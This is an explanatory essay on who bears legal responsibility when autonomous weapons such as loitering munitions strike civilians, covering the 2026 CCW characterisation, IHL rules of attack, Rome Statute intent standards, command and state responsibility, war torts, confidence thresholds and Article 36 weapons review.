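# Human control over autonomous weapons as a basis for legal accountability

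## Autonomous weapons and the question of who answers for them

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have had such weapons since about 1980, mainly guns that shoot down incoming missiles in places with few civilians nearby. Newer types search for radars or vehicles over land, sometimes for hours. If one of them destroys something the law protects, it can be unclear who answers for the strike, because no person picked that target. A common reply is that people still control the weapon by designing it, limiting its task and supervising it, and that the law can assign responsibility on the basis of that control.

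A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. A commander knows that enemy lorries carry ammunition along a road that civilian lorries also use, and sends out a loitering munition to attack the military ones. The munition is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until its sensors find a target, and then dives into it. Forty minutes later it hits a lorry full of flour and kills the driver. Neither the commander nor the engineers who built the munition, perhaps years before, ever saw that lorry.

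### How the weapon works

People decide what kind of object the weapon should attack and express that decision as a target profile, the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, gives examples in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026): the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. An operator assigns an area and activates the weapon. Sensors then scan the area, software compares what they detect with the profile, and a close enough match triggers the attack, all of which can be done without artificial intelligence.

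Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy is a loitering munition that attacks air-defence radars. The international lawyer Aurel Sari uses it as one of his models in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Operators can launch the Harpy without knowing where any radar is. It flies to an area they have programmed and orbits there for up to two and a half hours while its sensors search for radar emissions. Software compares the signature of each emission with a stored library of hostile systems. If one matches, the munition dives onto the emitter, but it breaks off the attack if the radar stops emitting before impact.

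The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range, follows the same sequence, but faster. It searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the object, without input from its operator. More than twenty other states have adopted it. According to the ICRC, crews can usually cancel or suspend an attack by a gun of this type. States have not agreed that the Phalanx selects its targets. Sari records that in 2018 the United Kingdom described it as detecting targets by parameters its controller specifies, not selecting them through its own reasoning.

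A guided missile may carry similar sensors, but its operator has already chosen the object it will hit. Some missiles fly to set coordinates. Others home in on the emissions of one known radar, and the seeker improves their aim without choosing among candidates. An observer who sees soldiers loading shells onto a lorry and sends a missile at it has chosen that particular lorry. The commander who launches the loitering munition has chosen a kind of lorry and a stretch of road, and the match between sensor data and profile determines which lorry is hit. The difference between guided missiles and autonomous weapons is a matter of degree. If operators widen a homing missile's search until its seeker may lock on to any radar of a certain class, the missile becomes, on Sari's account, much like the Harpy. He adds that people contribute to selection even with the Harpy, since they set the category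 and its criteria in advance, and he concludes that selection is not fully automated in any autonomous weapon.

Military and legal writers often describe a person's role by its position relative to a "loop" of decisions. With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks only when that person initiates or approves the attack. With a person on the loop, it attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, nobody takes part after activation. The Phalanx normally has its crew on the loop, whereas the Harpy needs no human confirmation once it has found a match. A weapon that always waits for approval is not autonomous in the sense used here, though some weapons can operate with or without approval. A weapon that attacks by itself under supervision is still autonomous. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy also counts "human-supervised" weapons as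 autonomous, though it has a separate term for them, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology.

### The characterisation that states adopted in 2026

States have argued over definitions for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons (GGE) adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains provisions on human control and, in paragraph 25, a working characterisation of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Such a system consists of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". It is "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention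 by a human being operating the system". In its comments on the draft, *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the characterisation workable and described it as the foundation for all the provisions that follow.

Shortly before the adoption, the Chair put some understandings on record, which appear in an automatic United Nations transcript. Under these understandings, a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. It falls outside the characterisation if the people planning the attack have themselves determined a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified. It falls within the characterisation if they have set only a category and the system determines which objects belong to it. Eight lorries that a scout has found parked in a wood would be a specific group, whereas "military lorries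 on this road" is a category. The munition in the invented case therefore comes within paragraph 25, and because lorries have drivers, it also meets the condition about loss of life.

Sari has doubts about two parts of the wording, which he set out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the blog EJIL: Talk!. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The Chair maintained that "operating together" conveys the same meaning. Sari thinks it may also cover loose networks in which one sensor finds a candidate target, another node validates it and a third attacks, with roles that change according to circumstances. Nobody could then say in advance which combination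 is the weapon. The word "capable" broadens the definition further, since a sensor might count merely because it could feed data into an attack. States might then have to put that sensor through the legal review that treaty law requires for new weapons.

The two doubts matter little if the munition on the road carries its own camera, processor and warhead, but they matter a good deal if a surveillance drone makes the sighting and software at a headquarters does the matching. More people are then involved in the strike, and it is harder to say which of them were operating a weapon.

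### The rules of attack and whom they bind

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons. Its rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to take other feasible steps to spare civilians.

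Under these rules, a tank is a military objective by its nature, but a civilian lorry requisitioned by an army is one only while the army uses it. In an ICRC example close to the invented case, a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over carries a high risk of striking similarly shaped trucks in which civilians are fleeing. The ICRC also holds that activating an autonomous weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. On that view, the commander on the road may have broken the law at launch, before the munition had detected anything.

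These duties bind states and armed groups, not the machine. States and armed groups can act only through people, and some of the duties expressly address those who plan or decide on an attack. The ICRC holds that commanders and combatants must judge whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement, whatever technical tasks they leave to a device.

There is disagreement over how a commander can judge an attack on an object that nobody has yet seen. The ICRC says the commander must assess, at activation, every strike the weapon might make in the whole area and period of its operation. Sari objects that the duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack, so nobody can fully discharge it at launch. He divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and establishing that this individual object is the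 target. With a weapon like the Harpy, people complete only the legal characterisation beforehand, and the machine does some or all of the rest. If Sari is right, a machine that cannot owe a duty carries out part of one, which helps explain why people worry about who answers when an attack goes wrong.

### The accountability gap

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gave the worry its best-known name, though its examples are civilian machines. Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through an operating manual that specifies what the machine will do. Similarly, a user who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case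 the maker is responsible. This division of responsibility fails when machines keep learning while in use. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own parameters to suit the building's traffic. Nor does he regard such mistakes as manufacturing defects, since learning by trial and error makes some of them unavoidable. He concludes that society can either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or live with a gap in which nobody has enough control to be responsible.

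In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asks who would be responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. In his example, an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Blaming the programmers may be unfair, since they may have warned of the weapon's limits, and a system that learns can make choices they could neither predict nor control. A commanding officer can be blamed for stray artillery shells because whoever orders fire accepts the risk that some will miss. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow argues, the officer would be punished for the weapon's decisions. The machine cannot be held responsible either, because punishment requires something that can suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but too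 little to bear responsibility themselves. Because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that deploying these weapons would be unethical.

Both arguments depend on more than autonomy in the sense of paragraph 25. Matthias's argument requires a machine that rewrites its own rules in use, whereas the Harpy works from a stored library of signatures. In the ICRC's view, a weapon that changed its functioning after activation in ways its user could not foresee would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so already unlawful. Sparrow stipulates a machine with reasons of its own, and concedes that existing autonomous weapons resemble other long-range weapons that may go astray. One reply to his treatment of the officer is that someone who releases a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its choices has made a decision, and a court can examine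 that decision even if it cannot trace the weapon's later choices to anybody.

Present weapons still pose a more ordinary problem, the legal accountability gap, in which an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm and the law can hold no person responsible. This can happen even with a simple machine, if each person involved had too little control over what it did, or knew too little, to meet the legal tests for liability.

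### Control as the proposed answer

Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replied to Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. A wider version of this answer includes people outside the chain of command, such as engineers. On this view, Matthias is right that responsibility requires control, but control does not end at activation. A strike by the munition depends on what people built it to do, what they allowed it to do on that occasion and what they failed to stop. An investigator could in principle name the people whose decisions led to each of these.

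People can control an autonomous weapon in three ways. The first is design and review, in which engineers, testers and lawyers settle what the weapon can do before anyone fields it. The second is setting operating limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks for a single use. The third is supervision, in which a person watches the weapon while it operates and can approve, change or stop an attack.

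To exercise control through any of them, a person must know the timeframe in which the weapon will operate, the environment it will meet and the objectives it is to serve. Suppose the commander on the road set the munition to stop searching at seven in the morning, but civilian traffic starts at six and nobody passed this on. The limit restricted the weapon but did not protect the driver of the flour lorry, and it is harder to blame the commander for the driver's death.

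## What a court must show to hold someone responsible

Who is held responsible for the death of the flour lorry's driver depends partly on the kind of case brought. A criminal court must find that a particular person committed a crime, which usually requires proof of what that person intended or knew. A claim against the state that launched the munition requires proof that the state breached international law, but generally not that any individual was guilty. A civil claim for compensation can sometimes succeed without proof of fault, though the driver's family might never get a court to hear it.

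*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines criminal and state responsibility. Much of the legal uncertainty it identifies is older than autonomous weapons. Courts and scholars have long disagreed about how much risk an attacker may take with civilian lives, and these weapons make the disagreement more pressing.

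### The crimes and who can commit them

Not every breach of IHL is a war crime. A commander who neglects to find out what traffic uses a road may break the rule of precautions, but Bo and colleagues note that no war-crimes provision covers that failure in itself. The offences closest to the lorry case are attacking civilians or civilian objects and launching a disproportionate attack. Both appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and in the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), adopted in 1998.

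An attack on civilians is a war crime under the Protocol only if it kills or injures someone, whereas under the Rome Statute it is enough to intentionally direct the attack at civilians, even if no one is harmed. Both treaties punish a disproportionate attack if the attacker knew that it would cause excessive civilian harm, but the Rome Statute sets a higher threshold by requiring the harm to be "clearly" excessive in relation to the "overall" military advantage. Where a treaty requires a death or injury, the prosecutor must also prove that the attack caused it. Bo and colleagues expect this to be difficult if nobody can reconstruct how the software reached its decision. It should be easier with a munition that compares sensor readings with a fixed profile.

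Article 25 of the Rome Statute gives the ICC jurisdiction over natural persons only, so neither the munition nor the company that built it can stand trial there. The article covers people who commit a crime alone, with others or through another person, and people who order or assist in it. The commander on the road would probably face a charge of committing or ordering the attack. An engineer could be liable for providing the means only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Someone who wrote careless code for recognising lorries had no such purpose. A war crime must also be connected to an armed conflict, which Bo and colleagues think would be hard to show for work that an engineer finished before the war began. The connection would be easier to show for a software update written during the fighting.

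### Intent, certainty and recklessness

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the mental element for crimes tried at the ICC unless another provision sets a different one. The accused must have acted with "intent and knowledge". People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

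The word "will" in Article 30 is usually read to require practical certainty. A commander who sends the munition to a road that only civilian lorries use, with a profile that matches any lorry, is practically certain that it will hit a civilian one, and so satisfies Article 30 even if the purpose was to test the weapon. On the usual reading, thinking that the munition might hit a civilian lorry is not enough. According to Bo and colleagues, many scholars have concluded that Article 30 generally excludes recklessness, which means foreseeing a risk and taking it without justification. Others argue that the word "intentionally" in the definition of unlawful attacks has its own meaning, which might extend to *dolus eventualis*, a continental European concept that covers people who foresee a harmful result and reconcile themselves to it. An honest mistake about the facts can also defeat the charge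 if it means that the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) accepted a lower standard, recklessness, in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003). Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994, while its troops sniped at and shelled the city's inhabitants. The Protocol punishes attacks on civilians committed "wilfully", and the Trial Chamber followed the ICRC's commentary in reading that word to include recklessness. A reckless person is one who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". Mere negligence, such as never thinking about the risk, is not enough. The Appeals Chamber later confirmed, in a passage that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, that an attacker can direct violence at civilians either deliberately or through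 recklessness.

It is less clear what prosecutors must prove the attacker knew about the victims. According to the ICTY judgment, the attacker must have been aware, or "should have been aware", that they were civilians. That phrase sounds like negligence, which the judges had just excluded, and the tribunal's own digest of the case, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (ICTY, 2003), mentions only actual awareness. If the victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution must show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant.

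The judges did not have to settle any of this on the facts of the case. They convicted Galić of terrorising the population, an offence that requires a specific purpose, and therefore dismissed the separate counts of attacking civilians. The judgment gives little guidance about a commander who was trying to hit ammunition lorries with an imperfect weapon.

### A known error rate of one per cent

Suppose tests have shown that one in every hundred strikes by the munition hits a civilian vehicle, and the commander knows this. A single launch does not satisfy Article 30, because the death of a civilian driver is an unlikely result, not one that will occur in the ordinary course of events.

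If each strike has a 1% chance of hitting a civilian lorry by mistake and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such hit in *n* strikes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for 100 strikes and more than 99% for 500. A commander who plans a long campaign can therefore be practically certain that the munitions will hit some civilian lorry. But a prosecutor normally charges a particular attack, and the risk in each attack was still 1%. Planners of any large bombing campaign can also be almost sure that some of their bombs will go astray, and if that alone proved intent, hardly any air war could be lawful.

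The driver's death is not enough to prove the charge of disproportionate attack, which depends on the harm the attacker expected. At launch, the commander expected a small chance of killing a driver and a large chance of destroying a load of ammunition. A court would be unlikely to find the expected harm clearly excessive.

Recklessness looks more promising for the prosecution. The commander was not certain that a civilian would die but accepted the possibility, which seems to be all that the ICRC commentary requires. But that definition, read literally, would also cover nearly every artillery officer who fires near a village. Bo and colleagues give a narrower common-law definition, which requires the risk to be unjustifiable. The rule in *Galić* about doubtful targets also helps the defence. If 99 out of 100 vehicles hit by the munition are military, a reasonable person could well believe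 that the next one will be too. So a court that followed *Galić* would probably want evidence of something worse than the error rate.

A one per cent error rate could mean that the software mistakes one in a hundred civilian lorries for a military one. Suppose that it also recognises nine out of ten military lorries, and that 99 of every 100 lorries on the road are civilian. For every 100 lorries that pass, the software will on average identify 0.99 civilian lorries and 0.9 military ones as military, so the first lorry that the munition hits has about a 52% chance of being civilian. A commander who understood this took a risk that is much harder to justify than a 1% chance of hitting a civilian lorry, and a court applying *Galić* could reasonably call it reckless. The same commander might still escape conviction if the court applied Article 30 of the Rome Statute, because a 52% chance is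 far from certainty.

A commander who knew the error rate and the traffic but never combined them is harder to judge. For disproportionate attacks, the ICTY required knowledge of "circumstances giving rise to the expectation of excessive civilian casualties", and judged that expectation by what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have foreseen. Under that wording, knowing both figures might be enough. For attacks on civilians, a commander who never thought about the combined risk seems merely negligent.

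Neither treaty makes negligence sufficient for these crimes, but national law may. According to Bo and colleagues, some states criminalise certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others treat the same conduct as a disciplinary or administrative offence. In the United States, ordinary military offences of causing death by negligence might apply. But negligence could be difficult to prove, because people who trust an automated system, or who work with one whose design is opaque, may never notice the sign that should have warned them.

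A prosecutor would look for such signs in documents. If the weapon's manual restricted it to roads without civilian traffic and the commander ignored the restriction, that is evidence of what the commander knew. Bo and colleagues similarly say that failing to take precautions is not a war crime but can help to prove an intention to attack civilians.

The law is also unsettled on whether failing to act can count as committing a war crime, as when an operator sees the munition turning towards a flour lorry and could call it off but does not. States negotiating the Rome Statute considered a general rule on omissions but could not agree on one. Some national laws do hold people liable for omissions.

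### Command responsibility

Commanders can also be liable for other people's crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a court must find that:

- forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime within the ICC's jurisdiction;
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control over them;
- the commander knew, or "should have known", that they were committing the crime or about to commit it; and
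- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to report it to the authorities that could investigate and prosecute.

For civilian superiors the third condition is stricter. They must have known, or have consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to the crime.

This doctrine is attractive for autonomous weapons because a military commander can be liable for failing to find out something they "should have known", a much lower standard than that of Article 30. In *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako would apply it to commanders who should have known that a system was likely to misidentify civilians and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. But he also concedes there that the doctrine presupposes human subordinates and fails when applied to autonomous weapons.

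The concession seems right, because Article 28 applies only if somebody else has committed a crime. A munition has no intent or knowledge, so it commits no crime by destroying the flour lorry. Some writers nevertheless compare a commander's relationship with such a weapon to that with a soldier. Bo and colleagues point out that this comparison conflicts with principles agreed by the GGE, under which accountability must not be transferred to machines and machines should not be treated as if they were human.

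The doctrine applies to a commander's human subordinates without any such analogy. Suppose a soldier who prepares the munition deliberately widens its target profile to include every lorry on the road. The soldier has committed a crime, and a commander who should have known about it can be liable as well. If the soldier widened the profile by accident, there is no underlying crime for which Article 28 could hold the commander responsible. The lower standard applies to what the commander knew about the subordinate's crime, not to the crime itself, so the doctrine helps least in the cases that cause the accountability gap, where no subordinate had a guilty mind.

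Effective control is also difficult to establish. A commander exercises it over soldiers through orders, training and discipline, but control over a weapon would have to come from its design and from the commander's ability to change its instructions or override it. Bo and colleagues cite the lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who hold that a commander keeps effective control by constantly monitoring the system in real time, with the ability to correct it or abort its mission. By that standard, a commander would lose effective control of a munition as soon as it lost its radio link. Buchan and Tsagourias also think a commander could be negligent for not installing an available software update that would have made the weapon more accurate.

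### Miller's model for human control

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Matthew Miller, a lawyer in the US Army, proposes to define "meaningful human control" as the control a commander needs to exercise responsible command. Many states and campaigners use the phrase without agreeing on what it means. Commanders are legally accountable for how they plan an operation, train their forces, restrict the use of force and respond to violations, even though they do not fire every weapon themselves. Miller thinks the law can treat autonomous weapons in the same way.

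Under his definition, a weapon must be designed so that a commander can understand what it can and cannot do, explain this to the troops, limit at least where and when it operates, and find out afterwards why it did something unexpected. Miller's main example is close to the lorry case. A weapon searches a road for tanks to destroy, and in tests it mistakes civilian objects for targets slightly more often than a person would. The commander can keep it on stretches of road far from towns, use it when there is little civilian traffic, or set up roadblocks. Nearer the towns, the commander may need to add further restrictions or a human supervisor.

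Miller accepts that a commander is not liable if a weapon does something nobody could have foreseen, but he denies that this is a loophole. If the guidance of a satellite-guided bomb fails for the first time and the bomb hits a house, the crew have probably not broken the law either. But the failure creates a duty to investigate. A commander who keeps using the bombs without investigating, when there is a risk of the same malfunction, violates that duty and may be criminally liable. Miller adds that if investigators cannot explain why a weapon acted as it did, commanders will probably have to restrict its use severely or stop using it.

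Miller's account works better as a description of what commanders must do than as a theory of criminal liability. He relies on Article 28 and similar rules, which still require a crime by somebody under the commander's control. He also argues that an unintended action can be unforeseeable only the first time it happens. That is plausible for one recurring fault, but a complex system can fail in many ways, and each kind of failure could be unforeseeable the first time. In his account, the death of the first driver only puts the commander on notice of the risk to the second.

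### State responsibility

A state can be responsible under international law even if no court could convict any of its soldiers. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as reflecting customary law, which binds all states. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

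Fault is not part of either condition. According to the Commission's commentary, unless the rule in question requires a mental element, it is "only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention". A state may therefore have broken the law even if each official involved did only something small and excusable.

Attribution should be simple in the lorry case. Armed forces are organs of the state, so when soldiers launch a munition as part of a military operation, the launch counts as the state's own conduct. The munition's later behaviour does not change that, although Mako thinks attribution becomes difficult when a system acts unpredictably and without specific human direction, and Bo and colleagues see an open question about how human conduct and machine behaviour combine. The conduct of private engineers is attributable to the state only in certain circumstances, for example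 if they worked under its instructions, direction or control, or if it later adopted their conduct as its own.

Breach is harder to establish, because the rules of attack set their own standards. Lawyers disagree over whether the ban on making civilians "the object of attack" covers only deliberate attacks. The rule of proportionality concerns expected harm, and the rule of precautions requires only what is feasible. States disagree about accidents. Bo and colleagues report that the United States holds that unintended harm from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland maintains that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the harm they cause, even when these result from a malfunction. The two positions may be closer than they look, since Switzerland also refers to unlawful acts, but it would give much less weight to the malfunction.

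State responsibility is most useful when relevant knowledge is spread among several people. Suppose someone on the staff knew when civilian traffic starts but never told the commander who set the time limit. A criminal prosecution would probably fail because no one person both knew about the traffic and set the limit. But the state had the information, and if its officers could feasibly have passed it on, their failure to do so may breach the duty to take precautions.

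A state can also breach its obligations long before an attack. The Protocol requires its parties to review new weapons and provide legal advisers to their forces, and the Geneva Conventions require states to teach their forces the law. A state that bought the munition without any legal review would have broken the review requirement even if the munition never hit a civilian. Bo and colleagues observe that other states rarely pursue such failures unless they lead to an unlawful attack. States have agreed on few standards for a proper review and need not publish the results.

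If a state is responsible, it must stop the wrongful conduct and make full reparation for the injury. But another state usually brings the claim. If the driver was a citizen of the state that launched the munition, as could easily happen in a civil war, foreign governments may have little interest in bringing one.

### Civil claims and war torts

The family could instead sue for compensation. *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes the obstacles, chiefly in American law. The US government is immune from claims arising from its forces' combat activities in wartime. Weapons manufacturers share much of this protection if they followed the government's specifications and did not conceal dangers they knew about. Even if no immunity applied, the family would have to bring a costly lawsuit in a distant country and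 prove that a complex machine was defective. Mako adds that the system's design and training data may be classified.

Courts have already applied these immunities to a highly automated system. In July 1988, the crew of the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and companies that had helped to build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both claims because the deaths resulted from combat. Iran also brought a case before the International Court of Justice, and the United States settled it in 1996, agreeing to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. The crew of the *Vincennes* had decided to fire, but the immunities did not depend on that, so they would presumably cover an autonomous weapon too.

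In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon may commit a serious violation of IHL without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, in which case there is no war crime. Domestic law deals with comparable cases through torts, civil wrongs that lead to compensation rather than punishment. Crootof proposed that states be liable for "war torts", which she defined as serious violations of IHL. For autonomous weapons she favoured strict liability, which does not depend on fault. In a 2022 article with the same main title, she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful acts of war.

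In that broader form, war torts would make the dispute between the United States and Switzerland much less important, since the driver's family would be entitled to compensation whether the strike was an accident or a breach. Paying for every such death would also give armies a financial reason to choose better weapons and tighter limits. But the states that use these weapons would have to agree to pay, and they have shown little sign of wanting to. *Mind the Gap* raised the more basic objection that compensation without fault may help the victims but holds nobody accountable. Whether that is a defect depends on what one wants from accountability. Crootof separates compensating for a wrong from punishing a wrongdoer, and accepts that sometimes there may be nobody who deserves punishment.

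### Whether the person who orders the attack is always answerable

Some military lawyers think new forms of liability are unnecessary. They say that an autonomous weapon never launches itself on a mission, and that whoever orders the attack is answerable for it, as with any other weapon. Miller takes a similar view, writing that responsibility will rest on commanders, as it always has. Bo and colleagues report a related position, that IHL requires a single person, such as the commander, to be responsible for the decision to use the weapon.

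The reply is correct that there is always a human decision to examine, but a court can examine a decision without finding it criminal. The table shows how five versions of the lorry case might end, all with the same order and the same death. The outcomes given are judgements about unsettled law, since no court has tried such a case.

| What the commander knew at launch | Article 30 | Recklessness, as in *Galić* | State responsibility |
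|---|---|---|---|
| The profile matches any lorry, and only civilian lorries use the road | Met | Met | Yes |
| The first match is as likely to be civilian as military | Probably not met | Probably met | Probably, for an indiscriminate attack |
| One strike in a hundred hits a civilian vehicle; the commander chose the quietest hours | Not met | Probably not met | Only if further precautions were feasible |
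| Nothing about civilian traffic, though one question to the staff would have revealed it | Not met | Not met, as this is negligence | Probably, for failing to take precautions |
| Nothing of a software fault that no test could have found | Not met | Not met | Disputed |

In the first version the reply holds completely, and in the second it holds wherever courts accept recklessness. It fails in the fourth, because neither the ICC nor a court that follows *Galić* could convict the commander, even though the commander was at fault and the attack was probably unlawful. Defenders of the reply can argue that the commander might still face a court martial for negligence under national law, or lose the command. That is a form of accountability, but it depends on the commander's own state choosing to act, and some states may have no suitable offence.

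The two sides argue mostly over the last version. Those who see no accountability gap treat the strike as an accident, like a bomb whose guidance failed, for which nobody deserves punishment. If the harm was not unlawful, then strictly speaking there is no gap either. Critics can answer that the comparison assumes the fault was as rare and as hard to find as a broken guidance unit. That depends on how the munition's makers designed and tested it, which the commander may have been unable to check.

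## Control through design, testing and legal review

By the time a commander first sees the munition, other people have decided most of what it will do when it detects a lorry. Engineers have written the target profile, decided how close a match must be before the munition attacks, and programmed what it does if its radio link fails. Testers have measured its error rate, and lawyers have advised on whether the state may use it. All of them have real control over the weapon, but they exercise it so early that it is difficult to hold them liable for the death of a particular driver.

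### What the makers decide

Engineers choose the features that make up a munition's target profile. If they use only length, wheel spacing and engine heat, the profile will also match a civilian flour lorry of the same make as the army's. They could add a feature that only military lorries have, such as signals from a military radio, but the munition would then not attack military lorries whose crews keep the radio off. If its sensors cannot tell military lorries from civilian ones, the commander can protect the civilian ones only by keeping the munition away from places where they may be.

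Engineers also decide what the munition does when it loses contact with its operators. It could circle until the link returns, crash in an empty field or carry on attacking. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published on the website Just Security, describes two weapons that differ in this respect. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep chasing a target after losing the link, but only if a person had already chosen that target. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous, can reportedly select and attack targets without any link.

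Some weapons can select targets but wait for a person because the manual requires it. Such a rule is weaker than a software lock because a unit under pressure can ignore it.

The makers must also decide whether the software may change after delivery. They can freeze it, update it, or let the munition adjust itself as it gathers data.

### Choosing the confidence threshold

The munition's software gives each lorry a score between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the profile. If the score reaches a set threshold, the munition attacks. Suppose these munitions examine 1,000 lorries, 100 military and 900 civilian. The figures in the table are invented.

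| Threshold | Military lorries attacked | Military lorries missed | Civilian lorries attacked | Civilian share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 95 | 5 | 45 | 32% |
| 0.80 | 90 | 10 | 9 | 9% |
| 0.90 | 75 | 25 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 60 | 1 | 2% |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 spares 36 more civilian lorries and lets only five more military ones through, so the choice is easy. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 spares only two more civilian lorries and lets 35 more military ones through. Choosing between those last two settings means deciding how many loads of ammunition to let through to spare one civilian driver. This resembles the judgement required by the rule of proportionality. However, an attacker is legally expected to make that judgement for a particular attack, while an engineer may make it once for all roads.

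The score is easy to misread as a probability. In the table, 41 lorries score at least 0.60 but less than 0.80, and only five of them are military, so a commander who took a score of 0.75 to mean "75% certain" would be badly wrong. The results also depend on the mix of civilian and military traffic. With a threshold of 0.80, the munition has the same error rates as in the earlier example, but the civilian share of attacks is 9% here, compared with about 52% in that example, where nearly all the traffic was civilian.

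A manufacturer may choose the threshold, a defence ministry may specify a maximum error rate, or the design may let the commander adjust the setting before launch. In the United States, the main policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It assigns oversight of minimum standards of risk and reliability to the under secretary for research and engineering. It also acknowledges the trade-off, explaining that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not "never engaging targets", but it does not specify what level is acceptable.

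Testers then have to show that the munition meets the chosen standard. To be 95% confident that it misidentifies fewer than one in 100 civilian lorries, they must test it on 299 of them without an error, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. For a limit of one in 1,000, they need almost 3,000 lorries without an error. Even then, the result holds only for lorries and surroundings like those in the test.

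### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A state that buys a weapon abroad has the same duty and cannot simply rely on the seller's review. The article leaves the procedure to each state. Typically, lawyers in the defence ministry or the armed forces carry out the review, with advice from engineers, weapons specialists and doctors. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

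Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon, as one bans blinding lasers, and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. A munition with an ordinary explosive warhead should pass both tests. Reviewers also ask whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that its users cannot direct it at a military objective or limit its effects. The answer depends on where users send the munition. It may be lawful on a desert track that only the army uses. Because Article 36 refers to "some" circumstances, reviewers can approve the munition on the condition that nobody sends it to a road with civilian lorries or sets the threshold below 0.90.

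According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, reviewers consider the normal use that the state expects at the time, so they do not have to foresee every possible misuse. This is reasonable, but it limits what an approval can prove. If the army bought the munition for use in the desert and later used it on a busy road, the approval is very weak evidence that the later use was lawful.

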